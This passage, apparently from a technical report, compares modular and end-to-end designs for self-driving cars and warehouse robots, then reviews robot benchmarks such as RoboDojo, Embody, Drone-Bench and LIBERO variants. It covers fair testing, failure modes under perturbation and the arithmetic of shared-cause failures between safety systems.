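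The CLA's system is also level 2 driver assistance, so a person must watch the road. Its record will be weak evidence of how well the two stacks would perform without a driver.

NVIDIA's documents conflict about where Alpamayo runs. The DRIVE AV page describes it as deployed on the end-to-end stack. A more detailed page from August 2026 says that the published models run only in the cloud. Developers train smaller models to imitate them (distillation) and put those in the car. NVIDIA expected the first production vehicles with these smaller models around late 2026 or early 2027. The hardware supports the second account, since Alpamayo 2 Super used more than 70 gigabytes of memory in testing and NVIDIA's car computer has 64. Tests of the published model are therefore only indirect evidence about the one in the car.

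Wayve, a British company, is harder to classify. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, agrees in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that the system is one huge network that takes in sensor data and outputs motion. But he adds that developers can't rely on more data alone to eliminate hallucinations, so the architecture itself has to be safe. Wayve's published diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", but Understanding AI couldn't find any details of how it works.

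Carmakers may add their own checks. S&P Global's *Nissan unveils ProPILOT featuring AI in Ariya prototypes for urban navigation* describes prototypes that combine Wayve's software with Nissan's lidar-based perception. The chipmaker Qualcomm combines Wayve's software with its own active safety systems. Whether conventional software can overrule Wayve's model may therefore depend on the car, so a buyer should ask about the exact version on offer.

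Any safety layer takes time to run. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, warn that a check can delay a correct decision until it is too late to help. A vehicle moving at 15 metres per second travels 75 centimetres during a 50-millisecond check.

### An end-to-end model alone

Tesla hands the largest share of the system to a general model. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026) describes one network that takes in camera video, maps, navigation, sound and the car's own motion, and outputs the next steering and acceleration commands. Tesla has shipped its self-driving software to 1.3 million vehicles, and its taxis in Austin, Houston and Dallas drive with nobody at the wheel.

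Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, does not describe a conventional stack that checks the network. Each car has two processors, each with a copy of the network, and the copies cross-check each other. If one processor breaks, the other can drive. This protects well against hardware faults, but copies of one network will probably make the same mistake when they receive the same scene, which would be a common-cause failure.

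Tesla's engineers can still inspect a good deal because the network also outputs detected vehicles, traffic lights, road boundaries, a 3D reconstruction and explanations in words. If the car parks too close to another, they can check whether the reconstruction was wrong.

The object list from an end-to-end driving network is weaker evidence of why the car acted as it did than the object list in a modular stack. A modular planner works from its list, so it can't plan around a pedestrian the list omits. Tesla's network outputs the list and the steering command separately, so one can be right while the other is wrong. Written explanations have the same weakness. NVIDIA reports that extra training made the first Alpamayo model's reasoning 37% more consistent with its driving, so the two must have disagreed fairly often before.

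The format of the output also affects what a safety layer could check. Alpamayo outputs a path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds, or 96 metres at 15 metres per second. A safety layer can compare that whole path with nearby objects before the car follows it. A single steering and acceleration command gives it much less information to check. A model that outputs a path is therefore the better choice for a builder who might add a safety layer later.

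With no separate planner to test, most testing has to cover the whole system. Tesla trained a second network to simulate what the cameras would record after each action. Its engineers can replay an old failure, such as passing too close to someone walking a dog at night, and see whether new software does better.

### The case for each design

Elluswamy's main argument for end-to-end driving is that nobody can write down everything people want from a driver. For example, going round a large puddle is sensible when the oncoming lane is visibly empty, but a rule against entering that lane would forbid it.

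A modular designer can reply that a safety layer needs only a few firm limits and can leave such judgements to the learned model. But those limits are hard to choose. A layer that enforces all traffic laws would stop the car from going round the puddle, and a layer that allows exceptions needs some way to judge them. Restricting the layer to preventing collisions is probably better, although this would let the car break traffic laws.

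Elluswamy also argues that modules pass on too little information. In one of Tesla's videos, a car ahead starts to skid away from the Tesla's path, and the Tesla slows before the other car hits a barrier and comes back towards the Tesla. A planner that received only positions and speeds might not brake. Waymo addresses this problem by passing embeddings alongside the object list. This preserves more information and still lets engineers check the list, but they can no longer read everything the planner uses.

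Modular designs are easier to repair because engineers can often trace a failure to one part and replace it. Elluswamy replies that fixing one problem often creates another, and that a single large network can learn from all the difficult cases at once. This is a fair criticism of a stack with dozens of hand-tuned parts, and Waymo has moved to fewer, larger models for a similar reason. But retraining a single network can change any part of its behaviour, so every update needs a full set of tests. Replacing one part of a modular stack leaves the others unchanged, though engineers still have to test how they work with the new one.

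Some evidence supports the hope that larger models will handle rare situations. Tesla's software drove in China before the company had trained it on any Chinese data, and in one video it reversed a long way along a narrow mountain road to let another car pass. However, selected videos don't show how often a system fails.

NVIDIA's figures for its Alpamayo driving models suggest that size alone may not add much. Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 both have 10 billion parameters, but the average distance between the real path and the best of six predicted paths fell from 1.22 metres with the first to 0.916 with the second. Alpamayo 2 Super is more than three times as large and was trained on more data, but the distance fell only slightly further, to 0.911 metres. The score in simulated driving rose from 1.37 to 1.50, with overlapping margins of error. These figures cover only one family of models and don't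 separate the effect of size from that of the other changes.

Waymo has tried purely end-to-end systems, and its software chief, Srikanth Thirumalai, says they did not meet the company's safety standard at its operating scale. Waymo's experience makes his claim somewhat more credible, but the company published no figures for the comparison. Axios points out in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that Waymo also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because stricter standards would favour the company with the longest record. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told the journalist Norihiko Shirouzu that end-to-end systems should be faster to develop, but would not call either technology safer.

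For someone judging a particular machine, whether anything can stop it when the main model is wrong matters more than its label. A second component is most useful when its sensors and training differ from the main model's, because the two are then less likely to fail at the same time.

### Choosing for the warehouse robot

The warehouse operator has the same five options.

| Design | What it replaces | What engineers can still check | New hazard |
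|---|---|---|---|
| General model used offline | Nothing on the robot | Every part, with the existing tests | The detector learns labelling mistakes, and the tests contain the same mistakes |
| Planner that calls fixed skills | The software that turns orders into commands | Every command, the detector, the route planner and each arm skill | A skill runs at the wrong time, such as setting a box down where someone is kneeling |
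| General perception model | The person detector | The object list, the route planner and each arm skill | The model is slower, or misses people the old detector would have found |
| VLA under a safety layer | The detector, the route planner and the arm skills | The planned path, if the model outputs one, and the safety layer | The layer uses the same camera and misses the same person |
| VLA alone | The detector, the route planner and the arm skills | The robot's overall behaviour, the motor controllers and the emergency stop | One bad update damages driving, detection and arm control together |

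The worker's order is to fetch two blue boxes and go round the wet patch. A planner that calls fixed skills can fetch the boxes if the existing software can tell which ones are blue. It can't avoid the wet patch, because the patch isn't on the stored map and the person detector doesn't mark it.

A general vision model could find the patch and mark it on the map as a forbidden area, and the existing route planner would then avoid it. The operator can keep the person detector, and the robot can stop if either model finds a person.

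How much safer this makes the robot depends on whether the two models miss the same people. Suppose each misses 1% of them. If the misses are independent, both models miss one person in 10,000:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

If they miss the same people, such as those half hidden behind a shelf, together they still miss one in 100. The robot will also stop more often for people who aren't there.

This combination carries out the whole order without a VLA. A VLA might still be worth having for the arm if the fixed skills often drop crushed or torn boxes. The operator could let the VLA move the arm only when the wheels have stopped and nobody is within reach, and leave the driving to the old stack.

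If the operator wants the VLA to drive as well, the safety layer should have its own view of the aisle. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* describes a forklift system in which fixed cameras monitor the loading area and trigger safety functions as soon as a person enters. Cameras above the warehouse aisles could detect a worker behind a shelf before the robot's camera could.

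## Testing whether the general model does the job as well as the narrow ones

Suppose the warehouse operator takes the cautious option and lets a VLA move the arm only while the wheels stand still. The operator then has to find out whether the VLA handles boxes at least as well as the old arm skills. The operator can't tell this from published scores, because they come from other robots doing other tasks. But robot benchmarks are good examples of how to run such a comparison and how misleading a careless one can be.

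### Setting up a fair comparison

Both systems should do the same tasks on the same robot. If only the VLA gets a better camera, nobody can tell whether the model or the camera caused a difference in results. The operator could lay out a few hundred shelf scenes, some with torn boxes or bad light, photograph each one, and rebuild it from the photo for each system.

A fair test also requires tuning the old skills first. An engineer keen on the new model may spend weeks on its training data and then compare it with skills that nobody has adjusted since the boxes changed. The VLA would probably win, but a week of tuning might have made the old skills perform as well.

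Whoever scores the attempts should not know which system made them. Whether a box sits safely on a bench is partly a matter of judgement, and people tend to be generous to the system they hope will win. The two systems may move so differently that scorers can identify them from a video, so for some questions the scorers should see only a photograph of the result.

Each system should try every scene several times, since a flow-matching model can produce different movements from the same image. The operator should then report the best and average results separately. If the VLA lifts a crushed box once in ten attempts, the best result shows that the robot can do it, and may suggest what next year's model will do routinely. The packing staff would get the average, which is a 10% success rate. For dropped boxes and contact with people, the worst result matters more than the best or the average.

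The test scenes should also be new to the system and to the people who tuned it. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a simulated test in which each language model practises five times on each of ten tasks and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. The testers then score it on ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

### RoboDojo

The benchmark *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) follows most of these rules. It tested 30 robot policies on 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, and ten of those policies on 18 real tasks. The simulated tasks fall into five groups.

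| Group | Tasks | What it measures | Best policy's success, July 2026 | Human operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 12 | Doing a known task with new backgrounds, lighting, clutter and objects | 9.3% | 87.8% |
| Precision | 8 | Fine placement, such as putting tubes into narrow holes | 12.0% | 64.0% |
| Long-horizon | 8 | Finishing a chain of steps that depend on one another | 14.9% | 74.3% |
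| Memory | 6 | Using something the robot saw earlier and can no longer see | 12.1% | 74.3% |
| Open | 8 | Following instructions for tasks that had no demonstrations | 1.7% | 79.8% |

The policies could learn from 100 demonstrations of each task outside the Open group. Chen and colleagues trained most policies three times from different random starting points and ran each version 50 times per task, so the published figures for those policies are averages over 150 attempts. On the real robots, each policy got ten attempts per task. Staff matched each scene to a saved image overlaid on the live camera view, and three people scored every attempt separately under a double-blind protocol.

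No policy did well. The best one in simulation, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, completed an average of 8.8% of its attempts across the five groups, while skilled people steering the same simulated robot completed 76%. On the real robots, π0.5 did best, completing 12.8% of its attempts, while people completed all of theirs.

The real-robot figure is higher only because the tasks differ, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure the gap between simulation and reality. The rankings are more informative. Of the ten policies that took both tests, InternVLA-A1 came eighth in simulation and second on real robots, while X-VLA fell from second to fifth. An operator who relied on the simulated ranking alone could easily have chosen the wrong model.

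Changing the scene lowered scores by more than most policies differed from each other. RoboDojo also gives a score out of 100, with credit for partly finished tasks. In the Generalization group, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA scored 22.0 in scenes like those of its demonstrations and 1.6 after the researchers changed the background, lighting, clutter and objects. The warehouse test should include this kind of change, known as distribution shift, for example by running after dark and with next season's packaging.

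The real-world tests also revealed behaviour that a success rate doesn't measure. A policy called DM0 moved so erratically that staff had to watch it closely, whereas in simulation the same movements would only have lowered its score.

### GPT-6 Astra takes the lead

In September 2026 a general language model took first place in this ranking. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), some of whom belong to the RoboDojo team, had GPT-6 Astra choose each gripper position while ordinary software computed the path between positions. Astra had no special training for robots. It completed 22.5% of 2,100 attempts, more than any of the 40 public robot policies then in the ranking. GPT-5.5 completed 0.9% with the same set-up, so the result is weak evidence about language models in general.

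The best of the public policies was DM0.5, a later relative of the erratic DM0. It beat Astra in three of the five groups.

| Group | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Long-horizon | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Open | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

The ranking depends on the Open group, where the robot policies had no demonstrations to learn from. Without that group, DM0.5 would lead 23.7% to 20.4%. An operator who wants workers to be able to ask for anything should probably give the Open group much more weight than one whose robot repeats a few known tasks all day.

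Astra does far better than the other policies on some tasks and far worse on others. It pushed a T-shaped block into place in 60% of attempts, while no public policy managed more than 0.7%. It aligned blocks in 50%, where the best policy managed none. But Astra never inserted the tubes, which DM0.5 did in 59% of attempts, and it built a tower in 2%, against 79% for the best specialist. A replacement can raise the average success rate and still lose a skill completely. The warehouse operator should ignore the average and require the VLA to match the old skills on each task it takes over.

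The comparison was not quite fair to either side, because only Astra received a text describing each task and its scoring stages, and only the public policies had the demonstrations.

RoboDojo also doesn't count the time a model spends computing its movements, although it limits the number of movement steps. Astra pauses for seconds at a time before its next movement, which Williams calls far too slow for most robot tasks. A stationary arm can wait, though it will move fewer boxes per hour, but a robot driving at 2 metres per second can't. When Zhang and colleagues tried the model on real hardware, some of its movements damaged equipment.

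### One model, three success rates

Astra soon lost its lead because other researchers got better results from the same model by changing the harness, the software that gives the model its images and turns its decisions into movement.

In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) started from the official RoboDojo harness and changed one part at a time. They kept every past image in the model's context and stopped each movement after about 0.8 seconds so that the model could receive a new image. These two changes raised the score from 29.7 to 38.0. Adding gripper readings, depth estimates and code to calculate 3D positions raised it to 50.3, with 43% of attempts fully successful. Each attempt then cost at least $12.53 in model use, compared with $3.76 for an early version. Some of the gain may be luck, because Wang and colleagues compared 19 configurations on the same 111 attempts and kept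 the changes that scored well.

A different harness, from *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), raised Astra's success rate at sorting objects by written instruction from 30% to 92%. Its success rate at picking a requested object off a moving conveyor rose only from 4% to 34%.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports the highest completion rate, with Astra completing 82% of its attempts. Astra had studied RoboDojo's demonstrations beforehand and was allowed up to ten times the usual number of movement steps. Its attempts took more than three hours on average.

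So the same model has had success rates of 22%, 43% and 82% on all or part of RoboDojo. None of these figures is wrong, but a safety argument that cites a score should also name the harness, the step limit and the material the model studied, and the model should be tested again if any of these changes.

The extra steps helped because a failed attempt in a simulator does no harm, whereas a real robot may break what it drops, and its joints wear out. When the same team put Astra on eight real robot set-ups, without demonstrations and usually with a one-hour limit, it picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials. It folded cloth in 2 of 4 trials on one arm and inserted a plug in 0 of 11 trials across three arms. Boxes are rigid, so the pick-and-place result is encouraging for the warehouse, but torn or crushed boxes, the main reason for wanting a VLA, may be closer to cloth in difficulty.

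Language models have since moved further ahead. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several benchmarks into one index, in which language models held the top two places on 23 November, led by GPT-6.2 Astra. Playground designed the index and also offers robot evaluations. It reports that the best language model completed only about one in ten of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark that uses real robots. Each completed task took around 30 minutes and cost around $115 in model use.

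### Embody and the choice of controls

Two months before Astra, Anthropic published a broader test of how well language models control robots. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) describes a suite called Embody, in which a model can control a robot by setting the force at each joint, writing a control program, training a new controller by trial and error, or giving commands to a ready-made robot policy. The robots range from a balancing pendulum to a simulated humanoid.

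How a model controlled the robot mattered about as much as which model it was. No model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor. When the models moved a simulated arm directly, they completed 0 to 5.5% of kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove. They did far better when a ready-made policy handled the movements. This fits the step-by-step approach to replacement, in which the general model first chooses among skills that already work.

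Embody reports two ways its set-up favoured the models. The researchers paused the simulator while a model computed its next command. Controlling a legged robot in real time would take about 83 commands a second, but the models took 2.5 to 5 seconds to produce each one. The researchers also reset the scene between attempts at balancing, which would not be possible for a warehouse robot about to drop a box on someone's foot. Only a few models kept the robot steady on the first attempt.

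These results were soon out of date. By October, Astra could study demonstrations and then succeed more than 97% of the time on a set of tasks from the same family as the kitchen tests, although each attempt took nearly an hour. The two tests gave the models different help, so the difference in results doesn't reliably show how much the models improved. Even so, an operator can't rule out a model because an older one failed six months ago, or approve a new version because the old one passed.

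### Specialists and generalists on the same tasks

In RoboDojo's July ranking, training a model on one task at a time gave it no advantage. π0.5, which starts from broad training, completed 6.9% of attempts. Among the few models trained task by task, SmolVLA completed 0.9% and ACT, a small 2023 policy that learns by imitation, completed 0.3%.

But beating ACT is weak evidence that a VLA would beat the warehouse's old skills. ACT learned each task from 100 demonstrations, and nobody spent years making it reliable. An arm skill that lifts the same boxes every day presumably works nearly every time, or the operator would have removed it.

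A specialist and a generalist can also work together. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) compared Astra alone with a combination of Astra and a version of π0.5 tuned for RoboDojo, on the same 50 task instances. Astra alone succeeded on 13 and the combination on 24. The tuned model supplied 86% of the movement steps, and Astra generated or corrected the rest. Astra alone still scored higher than the combination at sorting objects by written instruction (60 against 38) and at sorting objects in general (100 against 71). The specialist apparently helped with difficult movements, while the slower generalist did better alone when the main difficulty was understanding the task.

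*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* similarly found that π0.5 alone completed 6.9% of attempts and Astra alone completed 15.6%, while the two together completed 25.8% when Astra reviewed π0.5's proposed movements four at a time before the robot carried them out. When Astra only set goals for π0.5, without reviewing its movements, they completed 5.8%, no better than π0.5 alone.

Embody found the opposite, that a VLA did better alone than with a language model supervising it, although the best supervisors made it only slightly worse. The models were older, which may explain part of this. The rest is probably because the VLA was already good, since a supervisor can help only where the VLA would have failed and can otherwise only interrupt a good movement. Berman and colleagues did find that the strongest models helped on tasks the VLA couldn't do alone. Anyone who adds a general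 model as a checker should therefore test the robot with and without it, on both easy and hard tasks.

### Drone-Bench and the average run

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, looked at whether language models could make a small drone find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs split the job into five sub-tasks and built a benchmark, Drone-Bench, from them:

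- Reconstruct: turn videos of the office into a 3D model and a map of obstacles.
- Localize: work out the drone's position on the map from its camera view.
- Navigate: plan a route between rooms and fly it.
- Detect: find the person in the video, using a detector built from a photograph of their face.
- Follow: keep the person in view at a steady distance.

The models write software for each sub-task, and Andon Labs runs it in simulation. The baseline is software that Andon Labs staff wrote with the help of coding agents. These staff are AI experts but not full-time roboticists, so a specialist drone company would probably produce a stronger baseline.

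Andon Labs tested 15 models from three developers, and Claude Fable 5 did best. It reached the baseline on four of the five sub-tasks in at least one of ten runs, but on average it reached the baseline on only three. Across all the models, average performance trailed the best run by about six months, so a company that quoted only best runs would be reporting results that its model might not reach on average for another half a year.

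Fable 5 failed only one sub-task, reconstruction, where the best result was about 47% of the baseline. Andon Labs and Anthropic then tried the whole job on a real drone. Fable 5's software was noticeably better than the baseline at detecting and following the person. But errors in its 3D model carried over into localization and navigation, and the software flew the drone into a wall it had misidentified as a doorway.

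Someone who tested only detection and following would have called the new software an improvement. Every step has to work for the job to succeed, so a good average across the steps is little evidence that it will. The operator needs a result for each step and then one for the complete job. The flights were also slow and took place in one office with few people, which limits what they show about drones elsewhere.

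Drone-Bench also compares person detectors, and a narrow one did best. Fable 5 wrote that detector, which returns boxes like the warehouse robot's old one, instead of watching the video and locating the person itself. This is better evidence for using a general model to improve the old detector offline than for replacing that detector with a VLA.

### When a score supports a claim of progress

*The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of 582 papers, sets four conditions for treating a benchmark score as evidence of progress and concludes that current practice meets none of them.

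The test has to separate the best models from one another. On LIBERO, the most popular set of simulated tasks, several recent models score above 98%, and a difference of a point or two may be random variation. Newer tests can also become too easy quickly. 量子位 (QbitAI), in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), reports on Ember-0, a test by the robotics company XDOF with 16 tasks on real two-armed robots and 30 trials of each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of trials, and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, in 41.2%. XDOF expects models to outgrow the test soon.

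The score also has to measure what the claim is about. Nearly all the surveyed papers report how often the robot completes its task, and 58% report that as their only main result. A VLA could lead such a ranking and still swing its arm close to a worker's face. The warehouse operator should also count dropped boxes, hard contacts, emergency stops and near misses. Task success can mislead even about task success, because a long job multiplies small errors. A robot that completes each step 99% of the time will finish a job of 100 steps without an error in only

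0.99^100 ≈ 37%

of attempts.

Other researchers need to be able to compare the result with their own, but most studies on real robots use the laboratory's own robot, objects and rules for success. Many also run only 10 to 20 trials per task. With 20 trials, one lucky grasp raises the success rate by five percentage points. Only 17% of the surveyed papers report confidence intervals or a similar measure of uncertainty.

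A simulated score supports a claim about real robots only if someone has checked that simulator against the real robot. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) did this for Astra with 16 household tasks, each built in a laboratory and in a matching simulation. On tasks that mainly need good alignment, such as hanging up a hat, Astra succeeded in 80% of real trials and 67% of simulated ones. On tasks that also need controlled force, such as pulling the cap off a marker, it succeeded in 48% of both. It never completed a task that requires letting go and gripping again, such as unscrewing a bottle cap, in either setting. The number of successes on each task differed by at most one between the two settings. But with three trials per task, only a large difference would have shown up, and tasks that are too hard in both settings give matching scores even if the simulator is inaccurate.

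NVIDIA makes a more limited claim, that its RoboLab simulator ranks robot policies in much the same order as RoboArena, a benchmark on real robots. That ranking would help the warehouse operator choose between two VLAs, but the operator couldn't use it to predict how often the chosen one will drop a box, because a simulator can rank policies correctly and still get every success rate wrong. The operator can measure how often it drops boxes only in trials with the real arm and the real boxes.

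## Finding out how the general model fails

A success rate does not distinguish between a robot that stops short of the shelf and one that closes its gripper on a worker's hand. Before the warehouse operator can decide whether a failure rate is acceptable, someone has to find out what the robot does when the model is wrong and what causes the errors.

### Why test sets catch the failures of narrow models

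A person detector can miss someone, mark a person who isn't there (a false alarm), or fail to detect an object outside its class list, such as a ladder in the aisle. Engineers can find these errors by comparing the detector's boxes with a labelled test set, a collection of images in which people have marked the correct boxes. The comparison reveals objects like the ladder only if the labellers marked every obstacle, not just the detector's own classes.

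An average score over the test set can still hide a failure. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a developer who tunes training for the highest overall score and gets a model that never learned one road sign. Scoring each sign separately would reveal the failure.

A detector can be tested on a fixed set of labelled images because its output doesn't affect which image comes next. A vision-language-action model (VLA) controls the robot's movements, which change what the camera sees next, and many different movements can be right in the same scene. Engineers therefore have to let the robot act, in a simulator or in the real world, and look for failures that a comparison with labelled boxes would miss.

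| Failure | Warehouse example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | The robot drives on towards a person | Labelled images |
| False alarm | The robot brakes for a coat on a hook | Labelled images |
| Object outside the class list | The robot ignores a ladder | Labelled images with every obstacle marked |
| Misread or ignored instruction | The robot fetches the usual red boxes instead of the blue ones | Unusual orders in a familiar scene |
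| Correct perception, wrong decision | The robot registers a kneeling worker and still lowers a box there | Comparing the model's description of the scene with its movements |
| Confident action on a false picture | The gripper closes where a box used to be | Moving or removing the object |
| Errors that build up | A crooked grip early in the job drops a box later | Complete jobs, with every step recorded |
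| Changed behaviour after an update | The robot handles torn boxes better but passes closer to people | Old and new versions on the same scenes |

VLAs can still miss people or brake for coats they mistake for people. The last five rows list failures that a detector's test set was not designed to find.

### Instructions the model ignores

The LIBERO benchmark makes it easy to miss that a model is ignoring its instructions. Zhou, Xu and colleagues point out in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) that the benchmark's test tasks are the same as its training tasks apart from tiny shifts in where objects start. When they gave the robot the string "fdsgfdsgsd" instead of an instruction to put the salad dressing in a basket, it moved in almost the same way and picked up the salad dressing.

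In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction, and its success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero because the robot tended to carry out the task it had learned for that scene.

π0 can apparently infer some tasks from a familiar scene alone. In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), it received only a generic command such as "do something". It still succeeded in 43% of attempts on LIBERO's object tasks, but in only 2% on its goal tasks, where several tasks share one scene and the robot can't tell from the scene which one the person wants.

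This also helps explain why rewording tests disagree. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, ran six newer models on two such tests. The models averaged 84% on the rewordings in LIBERO-Plus but 71% on LIBERO-Para, a dedicated rewording test, where individual models ranged from 51% to 82%. LIBERO-Para uses the goal tasks, so a model that ignores its instructions probably can't score well on it.

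*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a better test, which starts from the layout of one task and gives the robot the instruction for a different task that is possible in the same layout. For example, the warehouse operator could ask for the box that the robot almost never fetches from a particular shelf. The wording of the instructions should vary too. *RoboPRO* (2026) has 50 rewordings for each of its 80 tasks, some with irrelevant chatter and some with indirect names, such as "the baked item" for bread.

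### Acting on a scene that is no longer there

Zhou and colleagues also removed the salad dressing from the scene. The robot reached to where the dressing usually was and closed its gripper on nothing. When they put a can of soup there instead, the robot picked it up. In a warehouse, a robot that failed this way might grab a worker's hand where a box used to be. The movement commands would look normal, so a program that checked only their size and direction would not detect the mistake. The wall collision in Drone-Bench was a similar failure.

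A robot can also fail when the model has located everything correctly. This is hard to confirm in a VLA that outputs only movements, because a wrong movement looks the same whatever caused it. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a model with a separate planner, which makes the cause easier to trace. Rewording the instructions did not lower its success rate, but rearranging the objects cut it by 21 percentage points, to 67%. The paper attributes the drop to the part that generates movements, which could not adapt its paths to the new positions.

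### Changing one condition at a time

Researchers find these failures mainly through perturbation studies, in which they change one condition, keep the task the same and measure how much the success rate drops. Fei and colleagues tested ten models this way with seven kinds of change, and Wang, Rao and colleagues later repeated the study on newer models.

| What changed | π0 (2025 study) | OpenVLA-OFT (2025 study) | π0.5 (2026 study) |
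|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2% | 97.1% | 96.5% |
| Camera viewpoint | 15.8% | 59.7% | 70.6% |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.6% | 37.2% | 75.1% |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% | 86.0% |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% | 96.8% |
| Background | 78.5% | 92.4% | 95.8% |
| Image noise | 79.4% | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Object layout | 70.4% | 77.1% | 86.5% |

The three models have almost equal scores in the first row but very different scores in the rows below. Among the six newer models, ordinary scores differed by only 1.6 points, but average scores under non-language changes differed by 14.6. The model with the best ordinary score came fifth once conditions changed, so ordinary LIBERO scores are almost useless to an operator choosing a model.

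Changes in lighting reduce performance less than one might expect, and Fei and colleagues traced this to cameras on the robot's wrist. With the main camera blacked out, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts using the wrist camera alone. The success rate of OpenVLA, which uses only the main camera, fell from 76.5% to 4.4% when the lighting changed.

Newer models have closed some of these gaps but not others. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a world action model that succeeds in 96.2% of attempts from a changed starting pose, compared with 6.6% for π0. But the new model succeeds in only 60.9% of attempts with a moved camera and 58.4% with a changed layout.

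A general model can also fail when the robot itself changes, for example when a forklift knocks a camera bracket or the gripper pads wear down. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied eleven properties of the robot at five levels of severity and tested nine models over 881,500 attempts. Average success across the eight models run on the full test fell from 93% to 91% at the mildest level, 77% at the middle level and 51% at the highest. Moving the main camera reduced success the most.

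Some of these faults leave the image unchanged. If someone recalibrates the arm badly, the arm moves at an angle to every command, though the picture looks normal. This hardly affected X-VLA, probably because it outputs target positions and can keep correcting towards them. Models that output small relative movements can accumulate the error. But X-VLA was among the worst when the camera moved, so the operator needs a separate test result for each kind of fault.

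Testing one change at a time also misses failures that occur only when two or more changes are combined. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, tested six models on the same 400 set-ups, first with each of six changes alone and then with all six together. With mild changes, one model, VLA-JEPA, failed 13% of the combined tests. Three quarters of those failures were in set-ups where it had succeeded with each change alone. The operator should therefore test a moved camera, bad light and an oddly worded order together as well as separately.

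All these results come from simulated arms at a table, so the percentages won't apply to the warehouse, but the method will. *RoboSnap* (2026) describes a version for real robots that needs little equipment. The tester moves the object 10 centimetres, turns off the room light, lays a tablecloth, adds clutter, moves the camera, or starts the arm from another pose.

### Small errors over a long job

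If one failed step ruins the job, a robot that succeeds at 99% of its steps completes a 50-step job in

0.99^50 ≈ 61%

of attempts. To complete 99% of such jobs, it would need to succeed 99.98% of the time at each step.

A robot that recovers from its errors completes many more jobs. If it notices and repairs half its failed steps, its effective success rate rises from 99% to 99.5% per step, and it completes 78% of the jobs. Testers should therefore record how often the robot recovers, because a single success rate for the whole job doesn't show this.

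The formula assumes that steps fail independently, and it can be too optimistic. One of the VLAs in LIBERO-PRO could put a bowl on a stove and turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when Zhou and colleagues asked for both in one instruction. Multiplying the two success rates would have predicted a good result. Changed conditions also reduce performance more on long tasks. At the middle severity in LIBERO-RIG, every model run on the full test scored 5 to 18 points lower on the long tasks than on the others.

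### After fine-tuning or an update

Further training can change a model's behaviour in unintended ways. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT and a version fine-tuned on all four LIBERO task groups together. Under ordinary conditions, the original scored 97.1% and the combined version 97.6%. When the backgrounds changed, the combined version scored only 83.6%, compared with 92.4% for the original, though it did better when the lighting changed. An operator who checked only the ordinary scores would have approved the update without seeing that it scored almost nine points lower with changed backgrounds.

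Training aimed at one weakness may also fail to improve others. Cui and colleagues compared OpenVLA-OFT with a version trained on perturbed scenes. That version succeeded 79% of the time with a moved camera, compared with 59% for the original, but it did no better with a badly calibrated arm.

Comparing averages before and after an update isn't enough, because gains and losses can cancel out. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), a study of long household tasks, compares outcomes scene by scene. A mild change in lighting lowered the number of successes only from 59 to 58 out of 80, but seven successes became failures and six failures became successes. Some of these changes could be chance, so the operator should run each scene several times with the old and new versions and look at every scene that got worse.

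### Failures that two systems share

The operator may hope that a second system will catch whatever the VLA gets wrong. Suppose the VLA and a set of ceiling cameras can each stop the robot when someone steps in front of it, and each fails once in 1,000 such demands. If the failures are independent, both fail together in

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

of cases, or once in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each system's failures have a shared cause, such as a power cut or a kind of clothing that neither recognises. The joint failure rate becomes

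0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

or about once in 10,000, a hundred times as often. In a warehouse with 1,000 demands a day, that is once every ten days instead of once in nearly three years. Almost all of it comes from the shared tenth, so making either system better at its independent failures would hardly help. Even if only one failure in 1,000 were shared, the joint rate would double.

Different models probably share some failures because some scenes are difficult for any model. Sawada and Kasahara found that a model's failures under different changes overlapped more than they would if they were independent. They measured this within single models, so the overlap between two different models could be smaller.

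The same failure can also affect a whole fleet at once. If every robot runs the same VLA, and it fails to recognise people wearing a certain kind of clothing, those people are at risk around every robot.

### Road incidents

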